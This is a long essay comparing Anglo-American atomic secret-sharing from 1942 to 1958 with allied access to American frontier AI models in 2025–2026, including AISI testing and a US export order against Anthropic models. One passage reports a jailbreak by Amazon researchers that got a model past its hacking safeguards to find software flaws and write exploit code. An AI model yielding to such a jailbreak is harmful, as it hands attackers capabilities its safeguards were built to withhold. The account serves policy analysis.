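In December 1942 Bush, Conant, Groves and the service members of their Military Policy Committee asked Roosevelt to decide how much to tell the British. Their *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942), published by the National Security Archive, estimated that the American programme would cost $400 million, nearly three times what the government allocated to the NDRC's radar research in the whole war. It described three policies: ending the exchange, exchanging everything, or giving each side only the information it could use immediately. The committee recommended the third and explained what it would involve.

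| Work | What the British were doing | Exchange recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Separating uranium with magnets | Nothing | None |
| Separating uranium by gaseous diffusion | Testing a small plant | Unrestricted between the British and the American firms building the plant |
| Making plutonium and heavy water | Moving a research group to Canada | Scientific results only, no plant designs |
| Designing the bomb | Not stated | None |

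The committee started from the principle that the only reason for allies to share military secrets is to help win the war they are both fighting. The British had told the Americans that they would not build production plants during the war, so knowledge of American plants would not help them fight it. Withholding that knowledge would also make secrecy easier to keep. Conant had set out this reasoning in a letter to Bush the day before, and the committee's report repeats parts of the letter almost word for word. *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2012) reproduces the letter.

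By this principle Britain should have told the Americans nothing in 1940, when the United States was not fighting at all.

The committee also decided that there would be "no unfairness" in a cut-off. It argued that both countries had the basic ideas, that each had borrowed from the other on diffusion, and that Americans had discovered that plutonium would probably explode. The argument on diffusion and plutonium is reasonable, but this passage does not mention the Maud Report, which had done much to convince American physicists that a bomb was practical.

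Neither the report nor Conant's letter gives British commercial ambition as a reason, but Wellerstein writes that Bush and Conant worried that the British were thinking of post-war prestige and profit. The report predicts that atomic power could "greatly influence the entire world economic relationship". The director of Tube Alloys also came from a large chemical company, which added to the suspicion. Villa quotes a diary entry in which Vice President Wallace accused the British of trying to get more than they were entitled to. Fear of British commercial ambition probably influenced the Americans more than the official papers suggest, although their stated reasons would have led to the same policy.

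Resentment also played a part. Conant wrote in 1943 that he doubted the British would have kept passing information to the Americans if the Americans had given up research. This was unfair, since Britain had given centimetric radar to a country that had almost nothing to offer in that field. But his doubt was natural, because he remembered how the British had received Roosevelt's offer.

Roosevelt approved the restriction at the end of December, and the Americans told Akers in January 1943. The British retaliated by withholding information and scientists, and the Americans then stopped the exchange altogether. Bush wanted to settle the dispute by having the British scientists hand over what they knew and letting the Americans judge what it was worth. Tizard had gone to Washington on similar terms, but the British now refused them. Villa suggests that they knew how little a promise of fairness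 might mean, because they had persuaded Free French scientists to surrender their atomic work to Britain on the same basis.

### Churchill's appeals

On 16 February, Churchill (1943) complained to Harry Hopkins, Roosevelt's closest aide, that the War Department wanted news of British experiments while "refusing altogether any information about theirs". Hopkins asked for details. Churchill sent a history of the exchange on 27 February and a reminder on 20 March, and Hopkins promised to answer soon. In mid-April, according to the summaries in the State Department's *List of papers*, the Foreign Secretary, Anthony Eden, asked again and received another promise. Two months after his first complaint, Churchill was still waiting on Washington, much as Hill had waited on London in 1940.

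Britain had little to bargain with. The obvious bargaining chips were Canadian uranium and heavy water, a rare form of water that slows neutrons and so helps a reactor to run. Villa shows that these supplies were less valuable than they looked, although many historians have written that the Americans left Britain helpless by cornering them. Up to December 1943 the Belgian Congo had produced 6,500 tons of high-grade ore, Colorado 2,000 tons and Canada only 690. Losing the Canadian ore would have reduced the Americans' supply by 10 to 15 per cent. The heavy-water plant was in British Columbia, but the Americans had agreed to spend about $2.8 million on it and controlled the patents.

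Canada still had leverage over both Britain and the United States, and used it. In May 1943 MacKenzie, the head of its research council, warned Anderson in London that Canada would not support a team that competed with the Americans. In July he reminded Groves, very politely, that a government can easily break private uranium contracts. Howe then ordered the mining company to deliver only on MacKenzie's instructions.

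On the afternoon of 25 May 1943, Hopkins and Bush met Cherwell in Washington, and he explained why Britain wanted manufacturing information that it could not use during the war. The British government was less interested in commerce than in being able to make its own bomb soon afterwards. Bush saw this as strong support for the restriction, because information for a post-war bomb had nothing to do with winning the war. Churchill, however, met Roosevelt that evening and came away believing that Roosevelt had promised full exchange. According to a note to the record in the State Department's *Hopkins–Bush–Cherwell meeting* (1943), Roosevelt apparently did not learn what Cherwell had said until Bush told him on 24 June.

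Roosevelt kept his promise even after he learned this. On 20 July he instructed Bush to renew the full exchange "in an inclusive manner". Bush and Stimson were in London and met Churchill without knowing that the President had already decided. Churchill told them he had no interest in the commercial side. Anderson drafted an agreement and took it to Washington.

### The Quebec Agreement

Churchill and Roosevelt signed the agreement at Quebec on 19 August 1943. Its preamble, in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), gives the reason for pooling British and American "brains and resources" as speed, and notes that far the greater expense had fallen on the United States. The main terms were these:

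- Neither country would use the bomb against the other.
- Neither would use it against anyone else without the other's consent.
- Neither would give information to anyone else without the other's consent.
- The President would decide what share Britain received of any post-war industrial or commercial advantage.
- A Combined Policy Committee, with American, British and Canadian members, would oversee the collaboration.

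Scientists in the two countries would have full exchange if they were working "in the same sections of the field". For the design, construction and operation of large plants, there would be only "ad hoc arrangements" to help finish the project quickly. The agreement therefore kept much of the reasoning of December 1942. It still tied access to the work a country was doing, so a country without plants had no right to plant designs. The large change was that British scientists could now join the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico, from which the committee had wanted to exclude them completely in December. The Americans had already begun to relent. By March 1943 Conant had decided that help from Chadwick and several other British scientists was worth the risk of revealing design secrets, and he, Bush and Groves wanted Chadwick and Peierls to discuss the bomb with Robert Oppenheimer,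 the laboratory's director.

Groves made full use of this wording. Robert Norris, his biographer, explains in a comment on Wellerstein's article that the clause on plants let Groves control the flow of information himself. He kept the British almost completely out of Hanford, the plutonium works in Washington State. Only Chadwick visited it, once. The British learned about plutonium anyway from their work at Los Alamos.

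The value of Britain's contribution is still disputed. Lee quotes the Manhattan Project's official history, which called the British contribution "in no sense vital" and its technical and engineering side "practically nil". Wellerstein thinks the British made major contributions at Los Alamos, where four of them led groups. Both judgements can be right, because Americans did nearly all the engineering that turned ore into bomb material, while the British were most useful in physics and bomb design. The official history leaves out the Maud Report's effect on American physicists in 1941, which may have saved more time than anything the British did later.

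Villa argues that Roosevelt conceded atomic partnership in return for Churchill's agreement on the timing of the Normandy invasion. Stimson, Marshall, Wallace and Hopkins, whom Bush consulted on atomic exchange, were also the main advocates of the invasion, and none of them was inclined to be generous until the British had committed themselves. The dates fit this argument, since the Washington conference that ended on 25 May 1943 had set a target of 1 May 1944 for the landings. But the agreement does not mention the invasion, and the link is hard to prove. Britain clearly obtained access through political pressure and bargaining at the top, however, and American technical advisers had wanted to grant much less.

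The requirement for consent held throughout the war. Britain formally agreed to the atomic bombing of Japan, as *Britain and Hiroshima* (2023) points out, and so shares responsibility for it.

### From Hyde Park to the Act of 1946

In September 1944 Churchill and Roosevelt met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, and initialled a short memorandum. It provided that "full collaboration" for military and commercial purposes should continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". This was the clearest promise Britain ever obtained, since the United States could not end the exchange by itself.

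But Roosevelt never told his own government about the memorandum. On 22 September he called Bush to the White House without saying why, and raised post-war relations in front of Cherwell. Atomic Archive's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944) records that Bush complained to Stimson three days later, "much disturbed" that the President had apparently settled the question with Churchill without consulting the Americans who had studied it. After Roosevelt died in April 1945, the responsible officials had no authenticated copy of the memorandum, according to a State Department note, and Stimson had to ask the British for a photocopy.

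Both leaders were out of office within months. In November 1945 President Harry Truman, Mackenzie King and Clement Attlee, the new British prime minister, met in Washington and called for United Nations control of atomic energy and continued scientific exchange between their three countries. The British expected to replace the Quebec Agreement while keeping some provision for consultation on the use of the bomb. Bush, Groves and the Secretary of State, James Byrnes, opposed this, and Truman soon dropped it. According to a later State Department review, Japan's surrender had "caused a new orientation" in atomic relations between the two countries.

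Meanwhile, Congress was writing a law to move the bomb project from the Army to a civilian commission. Senator Brien McMahon's original bill allowed some exchange with other countries. In February 1946 the public learned of a Soviet spy network in Canada that included Alan Nunn May, a British physicist from the Montreal laboratory. Legislators then changed the title of the section on "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information". Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act in August. Its restrictions covered civilian as well as military knowledge, and passing on restricted data could carry the death penalty.

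When Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, it did not know about the Quebec Agreement, which the Act overrode. The administration disclosed the agreement to the new congressional committee on atomic energy only in 1947, when the last British government employee at Los Alamos was about to leave.

### The return to exchange

In January 1947 a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build a bomb. Ernest Bevin, the Foreign Secretary, said that Britain had to have one "with the bloody Union Jack on top of it". Lee dates the remark to October 1946, after Bevin had an unpleasant telephone call with Byrnes, while Brown connects it with the January meeting. Either way, American treatment of Britain had become an argument for a British bomb.

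The Americans then needed concessions from Britain, which still had a say over the use of the bomb under the Quebec Agreement and was receiving half of the uranium from the Congo while the American programme was critically short of it. In January 1948 the three governments agreed on new terms. Britain gave up its rights under the Quebec Agreement and some of its uranium in return for limited technical information. When the British programme caused alarm in Washington later that year, Bush, who had done more than almost anyone to restrict the exchange in 1942, told the Secretary of Defense in *British Plutonium Production* that he did not think the British had broken the arrangement.

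The new arrangement did not last. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and the British pressed for complete collaboration. In February 1950 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had gone to Los Alamos with the British, was exposed as a Soviet spy. Dean Acheson, the American Secretary of State, recalled that the talks then went into "a deep freezer". In 1951 Donald Maclean, who had handled atomic affairs at the British embassy in Washington from 1944 to 1948, defected to Moscow.

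Fuchs is the best evidence for the American case against sharing. Conant argued in 1942 that secrecy would be easier to keep without the British, and Wellerstein thinks Fuchs's spying proved him right. Sceptics made the same argument about radar in 1940, but the magnetron stayed secret for as long as secrecy mattered. Atomic secrets kept their value for longer, since a rival could use a bomb design years after stealing it. But some of the Soviet spies at Los Alamos were Americans, so excluding the British would not have kept the laboratory's secrets safe.

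Churchill, back in office, went to Washington in January 1952 hoping to shame Truman's government into giving Britain "a reasonable share of what they have made". He reminded the Americans how much of the work on the bomb had begun in Britain, but came home with nothing tangible. Britain tested its own bomb that October. Eisenhower, who became president in 1953, thought the McMahon Act too restrictive on allies, but Lewis Strauss, his adviser on atomic affairs, was less willing to relax it.

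The change came after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, which made Americans feel vulnerable to Soviet missiles. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, wrote to Eisenhower suggesting that the two countries pool their efforts, and soon went to Washington. By then Britain had fission bombs, aircraft to carry them and a hydrogen bomb programme. Congress amended the Act in 1958 to allow the exchange of weapon designs with allies that had made substantial progress of their own, a condition that only Britain met. The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement that July.

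### Why the exchange broke down

The most common British regret is that Britain waited too long. In October 1941 it was ahead in the science and Roosevelt was offering to pay, but by August 1942 it was asking for help. Villa's archival work strengthens this argument by showing that the Americans noticed Britain's rebuff and knew the reason for it. A joint project in Canada would have put British engineers in the plants from the beginning, and the committee of December 1942 could not have said that Britain had no use for plant designs.

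But the delay does not explain everything. Even without it, the United States would probably have moved the work home and put the Army in charge after Pearl Harbor, when it no longer needed to build on foreign soil. Congress would still have passed a law in 1946. If the joint plants had stayed in Canada, that law could hardly have shut the British out of them, but this is speculation, because American officials were still only discussing the plan soon after Pearl Harbor.

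Another explanation is that Britain never obtained a binding text. This fits June 1942 well, when an unwritten understanding left Bush and Conant free to recommend the opposite, but it fits later events less well. The Hyde Park memorandum was written and clear, but it did not protect Britain because it bound only the two men who had initialled it. A treaty approved by the Senate would have carried more weight, but it would have revealed the bomb during the war, and Congress could still have overridden it in American law by passing a later statute.

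Still, the text of the Quebec Agreement gave Britain a seat on a committee, access to Los Alamos and a formal say over the use of the bomb. In 1948 the Americans wanted to end this last right so much that they gave Britain technical information in exchange, which was more useful to Britain than the right had been as a guarantee.

The explanation that fits the longest stretch of events is that the exchange followed changes in American interests. Washington opened it in 1941, when it needed British science, and restricted it in 1942, when it no longer did. It reopened the exchange a little in 1948 to get uranium, and fully in 1958, when Britain had designs worth seeing and Washington feared the Soviet Union. This explanation is weak because almost any policy change can be matched to some interest in hindsight. It also fits 1943 badly, when the project's leaders wanted help from only a few British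 scientists but Roosevelt granted a much wider exchange for the sake of the alliance.

Delay therefore explains the crisis of 1943 best, and changed interests explain the period after 1945. The comparison with radar supports this, because the two countries kept exchanging radar secrets while both used the equipment every day and kept improving it, which always gave each a reason to want the other's next result. Britain had given its best atomic ideas by the end of 1941 and had no plants from which new ones could come. In 1952 Churchill appealed to what Britain had contributed ten years earlier and got nothing, whereas Macmillan could offer the results of a working weapons programme.

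## Allied access to American AI models, 2025 and 2026

In 1958 Britain regained access to American weapon designs as the smaller partner, and it is in much the same position with AI. American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the most capable models, known as frontier models.

A trained model is a very large file of numbers called weights. The developer sets the weights by running enormous amounts of text and other data through the model and adjusting them until the output is good. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Developers of "closed" models keep the file on their own machines, and customers send requests and get answers over the internet. Developers of "open-weight" models publish the file.

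The owner of a closed AI model can let an ally use it without handing over the model itself, whereas Tizard could hardly leave a magnetron with the Americans without revealing how to make one.

### What an owner can share

| Form of sharing | What the ally gets | Who can withdraw it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | Findings about what a model can do | Nobody, once the tester publishes them; the developer can refuse further tests |
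| Paid use over the internet | Answers | The company, by closing accounts or switching the model off; its government, by ordering it to |
| Pre-release access | Use of a model before it goes on sale | The company, because the agreements are voluntary; its government, by asking or ordering |
| Model weights | A working copy | Nobody; the owner can only refuse the next version |
| Training methods | The knowledge to make new models | Nobody |

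Customers pay for closed models by the token, which is a word or part of a word. Fable 5.2, a recent Anthropic model, costs $8 per million tokens sent and $40 per million produced, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. A request of 10,000 tokens with an answer of 2,000 tokens costs 16 cents. Through heavy use, a rival can also gain lasting capability by putting many questions to a model and training its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories, including China's DeepSeek, of doing this.

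An ally given a model's weights could run it without asking permission, although newer models would gradually surpass it. Sharing the weights would also give thieves another place to steal them from. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), told the *Guardian* that AI companies already lack the security to stop a hostile state from stealing their models (Butcher 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). Training methods would be worth more than weights, but only to an ally with the chips, data and staff to use them.

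The disputes of 2026 were about paid use and pre-release access, which an owner can end in a day.

### AISI and the companies

AISI is the British government body that tests frontier models. The government set it up in 2023, after a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and recruited staff from Google DeepMind and other leading laboratories. It has tested more than 30 models, according to an August 2026 article from the think tank CEPA. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, AISI found, and OpenAI fixed, more than a dozen flaws that could have helped users develop biological weapons. When Anthropic judged an early version of its Mythos model too dangerous to sell, it allowed only one body outside the United States, AISI, to test it. Within a week AISI published a warning that Mythos could break into critical infrastructure that had previously been secure.

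AISI cannot compel a company to hand over a model or to act on what it finds. Companies co-operate partly because its staff are good and partly because a government tester has national security information that the companies lack. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, can demand access to general-purpose models and evaluate them under the AI Act, but RUSI observes that companies are reluctant to let it in because it is a regulator. Britain therefore got access earlier because it had less power over the companies, but it had no legal claim if that access stopped.

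American officials also wanted to test models early. In May 2026 the US government announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had updated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic (Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). On 2 June President Donald Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to let the government see their most capable models before any other "trusted partner" does. Participation is voluntary, and the threshold for including a model is classified.

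### The Genesis Mission

Allies had already complained about access to American computing. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme that joins the national laboratories' supercomputers into one platform for AI research. In December the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, all American, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The founding order describes in detail the research agreements through which American companies can use the machines, but it has one sentence on international partners, about exploring collaboration "to the extent appropriate".

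Sofi argued in March 2026 that this shut out the wrong people. Australia and Britain are America's partners in AUKUS, a defence pact whose second part covers quantum computing, autonomous systems and military AI. Few places outside the Department of Energy have enough computing power to train such systems. Britain aims to have a new machine of that scale by 2027, and Australia is waiting for a secure Amazon cloud service due the same year. Sofi wants Congress to require the department to offer allies the same kind of agreement it offers American companies. Approval would be quick for agreed defence projects and case by case for the rest, and allies would keep control of models trained on their own secret data.

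He thinks the exclusion was deliberate, but his evidence does not quite prove it. AUKUS is a defence arrangement and Genesis belongs to another department, so officials may not have considered it. The vague sentence also leaves room to admit allies later, and 24 agreements in the first month are weak evidence of who will eventually take part. One practical obstacle is that the United States and Australia do not recognise each other's security clearances, so every researcher would need vetting twice. Still, as of early 2026 American firms could apply under published rules, and no such rules existed for Australian firms.

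### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards that blocked requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, which uses the model to find and repair flaws in important software.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement applied worldwide, including to foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models remained available.

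According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, the letter contained no detailed explanation of the security concern. The company understood that officials had heard of a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product. It also said that AISI, the US government and others had spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to break the safeguards.

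The jailbreak came from researchers at Amazon, who got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could use the flaw. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that all eight models it tested could write the same code. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result. But if the results are right, the order did not keep this ability from foreigners, who could get it from a Chinese model.

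### The legal basis

The letter was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can send privately to a single company to require a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new rule needs. According to Just Security, the department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. It had never before used export controls against a particular frontier model.

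Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two powers that Lutnick claimed:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows the department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

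The order applied to people inside the United States under the "deemed export" doctrine, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national there as exporting it to that person's home country.

The second power concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries, so it is an odd basis for an order that covered Britons and Canadians. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also questions whether using a model is an export at all. A user receives only an answer, not the weights or the source code. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department advised companies that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export. Congress has been considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. The bill would be unnecessary if the department already had that power.

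Commerce could answer that access amounts to a slow release because distillation lets a user extract part of the model. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares this to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule does not apply to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a patient engineer can work back from it to the source code. If that possibility does not count as a release, it is hard to see why distillation should.

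In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule specifically for model weights, and Trump's Commerce Department dropped it that May as a burden on American innovation. Without it, the department had no settled category for frontier models and had to improvise.

The objections look strong, but they had no effect that day because Anthropic complied within hours. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order, which was no longer in force a week later. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the order beforehand and that the law did not require such a review (S&P Global (2026)). A review would probably have given the State Department a chance to raise the effect on allies.

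### How the order ended

On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of "trusted partners", American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption also covered the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. A British engineer at a listed power company could therefore use Mythos 5 again, while the British government still needed a licence.

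Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to measures that included reporting malicious activity to the government and helping to develop standards for future models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). Anthropic says it also trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time, and promised the US government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, staff to work beside official testers, and a large allocation of computing power.

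These terms left allies worse off relative to Washington than before. Washington had more access after the dispute, while Anthropic was still negotiating with the US government over when international members of Project Glasswing could regain access to Mythos 5. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had secured an agreement to use the model only in early June, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

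American users had lost the models too, which probably helped to end the order sooner. A company that could check nationality instantly would have cut off only foreign users, and officials in Washington would have faced much less pressure to settle.

### Approval by request

That summer the US government got similar results with a request instead of another order. In late June two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, calling the limit a short-term step towards wider release within weeks.

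In July CNBC reported that new members of Project Glasswing and of Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme, now needed government approval. The White House said participation was voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed (The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026)). In August officials met technology companies to settle a pre-release security review that would apply only to closed models (TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026)).

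RUSI argues that companies had good reason to treat the voluntary preview in the executive order of 2 June as more than a request, because the government had shown it could issue a command instead.

### The September request

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. In *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, Stan (2026) reports that a senior American official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The official added that the developers were American and that the White House had treated every new frontier model the same way.

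The first reason has some logic. A model that finds software flaws is dangerous to whoever has not yet fixed them, so each government would like its own defenders to start first. But much of the same software runs in both countries, and AISI wanted the models in order to find problems. The request was also for a delay, not a refusal, but for a tester a delay can have the same effect, because a company can fix the flaws in time only if the tester gets the model before release. If AISI had received GPT-5 on launch day, OpenAI could not have fixed the flaws AISI found in it before release.

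The claim of a settled policy is harder to assess. Anthropic says that AISI helped test the safeguards on Fable 5 before its June launch, so the policy was either adopted later or had previously allowed American and British testers to work at the same time.

Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI, and its announcement limited the model to "a set of U.S. organizations". Butcher writes that the White House request prompted this. If so, officials must have made the request more than three weeks before it became public. Otherwise, Anthropic may have been following the approval system reported in July. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5, launched on 22 September, was the second model in a month that Anthropic had not submitted to AISI. OpenAI launched two models the same day. Both companies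 declined to comment on the request, so it is unclear how far OpenAI complied. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, publicly acknowledged that the institute did not have Anthropic's model.

As recently as August, one of the people who helped set up AISI told CEPA that the institute's partnership with the US government was "very robust" because of the two countries' intelligence alliance.

### The reversal

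On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had changed its mind and would again let American developers share unreleased models with AISI. The newspaper credited lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. Narayan confirmed the change the next day and said that Britain had worked closely with the United States to keep its access. He also credited a recent summit of ministers and technology executives hosted by King Charles.

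The terms of the request and the reversal are uncertain because neither seems to have produced a public document like the June letter. The reversal allows companies to share models with AISI but does not require them to. When Bloomberg asked whether the reversal would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Next Web's *UK says it will again test OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026)), but he was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models. Neither government appears to have announced a further change by early December.

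The two governments still disagreed about regulation. Narayan argued in the same speech that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, had promised to pursue common safety standards when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. Trump has argued that American developers should largely police themselves, but his AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) presents the reversal as part of a softening in Washington.

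### How allies responded

Within a week of the June order, more than 100 senior American and allied cybersecurity experts signed an open letter asking the US government to lift it. Some called the order self-defeating and said it weakened everyone's defences. At about the same time, G7 leaders meeting in France had lunch with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. RUSI says they did not discuss the order. The executives used the occasion to call for an American-led coalition on AI rules and access, one of several proposals for joint allied arrangements that followed.

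In Europe the order strengthened an existing campaign for independence. The European Commission had just announced measures to build up European AI and cloud computing. In Britain a group of companies including BAE Systems and Babcock announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model. France's domestic intelligence agency said in June that it would replace the data-analysis software of the American company Palantir with a French product, and its German counterpart has also changed supplier. The June order is unlikely to have caused these two decisions, because agencies take a long time to choose such software, but the German Marshall Fund cites them as evidence of the new direction.

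The Fund thinks that full independence is out of reach and expects Europe to use its own systems for national security data while businesses stay with American ones. It also notes that allies have bargaining power, because companies in the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea provide essential parts of the chip supply chain that American AI depends on.

A cheaper way to gain independence is to download an open-weight model. The AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. An ally that lost American access entirely would therefore fall behind by months rather than years, at least on these tasks. Neither Washington nor Beijing could take back a downloaded model, though Chinese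 developers could stop publishing new ones. But the most dangerous abilities appear first in the newest closed models, and the institute's work consists largely of finding those abilities before anyone else does.

After Trump announced his tariffs in April 2025, Microsoft promised European customers that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its cloud services in Europe. Anthropic disagreed with the June order but obeyed it the same day.

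On 13 October, two days after news of the reversal, Britain and Canada renewed an AI security partnership dating from May 2024. Under the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two countries will develop compatible security standards and share more information on AI risks, using the channels of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance for sensitive reports. Their AI institutes will regularly compare methods and findings, and explore exchanging staff and running tests together.

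The announcement does not mention the White House request, and officials must have begun work on the renewal before the reversal became public. The partnership gives Canada a way to learn what AISI finds, and would preserve some expertise in both countries if one lost access to a model. But neither country owns a frontier model, so their testers still depend on American companies for the newest models, and on the US government not to object.

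## How far the 1940 case applies to frontier AI

In 1940 Britain had the world's best radar transmitter but too few factories to exploit it, while the United States had factories to spare. Each country had half of what a large radar programme needed, whereas the United States now has nearly all of what a large AI programme needs. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75 per cent, China's at 15 and the European Union's at 5. In October 2025 the United States had the equivalent of nearly 1.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, almost 14 times the other six G7 countries' combined 79,000.

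The two cases differ in other ways too.

| Feature | Centimetric radar, 1940 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads | The smaller partner | The larger partner |
| Who can produce at scale | The ally | The leader |
| Who owns the technology | Mostly the government | Companies that sell it |
| What the ally usually gets | A device it can copy | Answers from a model it never holds |
| Whether the owner can take it back | No | Yes, unless it has shared weights or training methods |
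| How it leaks | Capture in battle, spies | Theft of weights, distillation |
| How long a lead lasts | Two or three years | Months |
| Why the leader might share | To survive a war | Sales, influence, safer allied networks |

### What allies can offer

Most writers on allied access start with the chip supply chain. Chatham House points out that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, repeats Judith Dada's longer list from the *Economist*: fast memory chips in South Korea, chip-making equipment in Japan, energy in Canada and Norway, industrial data in Germany, and talent and security expertise in Britain.

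These assets have produced less leverage than one might expect. guywj concedes that ASML has given Europe almost none and has, if anything, attracted more American pressure, because Washington can retaliate over defence, finance and trade. Canadian uranium and heavy water also seemed to offer more leverage in 1943 than they did. American companies already buy allied chip technology, so an ally gains leverage only by threatening to stop the supply, which is a much more hostile act than anything Tizard had to do.

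Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, still advise allies to look for such chokepoints. They sort possible futures by the speed of AI progress and by the "frontier premium", the gap between the best models and cheap alternatives. They expect chokepoints to be useful in almost all of these futures, especially those in which AI most threatens allies. If progress is fast and the gap is wide, Washington will have the motive and the power to cut allies off.

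Electricity is a closer match for the American factories of 1940, because the United States is struggling to connect new data centres to power quickly. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) modelled the finances of data centres and found that the date a site gets power matters more than energy prices or taxes. A year's delay costs an illustrative 100-megawatt American site more than $500 million over its life. If that cost rises in proportion to size, an ally that could supply a gigawatt a year sooner would save an American company over $5 billion. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy at Carnegie, told 80,000 Hours that allies should offer such sites in return for parity, meaning that any model on sale in the United States would also be on sale to them. He would have allies sign with companies rather than with Washington, because the companies would then lobby against a cut-off. But the American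 government can end access in a day, even though a data centre takes a year or more to build.

Britain's main offer now is testing. In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, a 2024 plan for allied work on AI threats, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues thought the British government might be further along than the American one in testing models for national security risks. AISI's findings are something like the battle experience that Tizard's officers brought. Every new model needs new tests, so this contribution does not run out the way Britain's atomic ideas had by the end of 1941. American government testers are trying to become equally good, and the contribution will lose value if they succeed.

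Allies can also offer researchers, although it is harder to say how many. Abecassis and colleagues count 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from or working in countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who left long ago for American companies and may not want to go back. Britain's best-known AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, is in London but belongs to an American company.

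### Government secrets and company products

The British government had paid for the magnetron and could give it away. Frontier models belong to companies, so an American president could not simply send one to an ally as Churchill sent the magnetron. Zelikow and colleagues see no prospect of public institutions matching the companies' money and staff. They think the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defence, would allow him to make companies join a defence programme, but they advise against relying on compulsion.

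Government and industry have also swapped roles. In 1940 the British government wanted to share its technology, but patent questions delayed the drawings of a private firm's gun turret. In 2026 the American government restricted AI companies that wanted foreign customers. Allies therefore have a commercial reason to expect help from American companies, which Tizard did not have when he arrived. The companies' interest in foreign sales helped allies less in June than it might have, because Anthropic obeyed the order the day it came.

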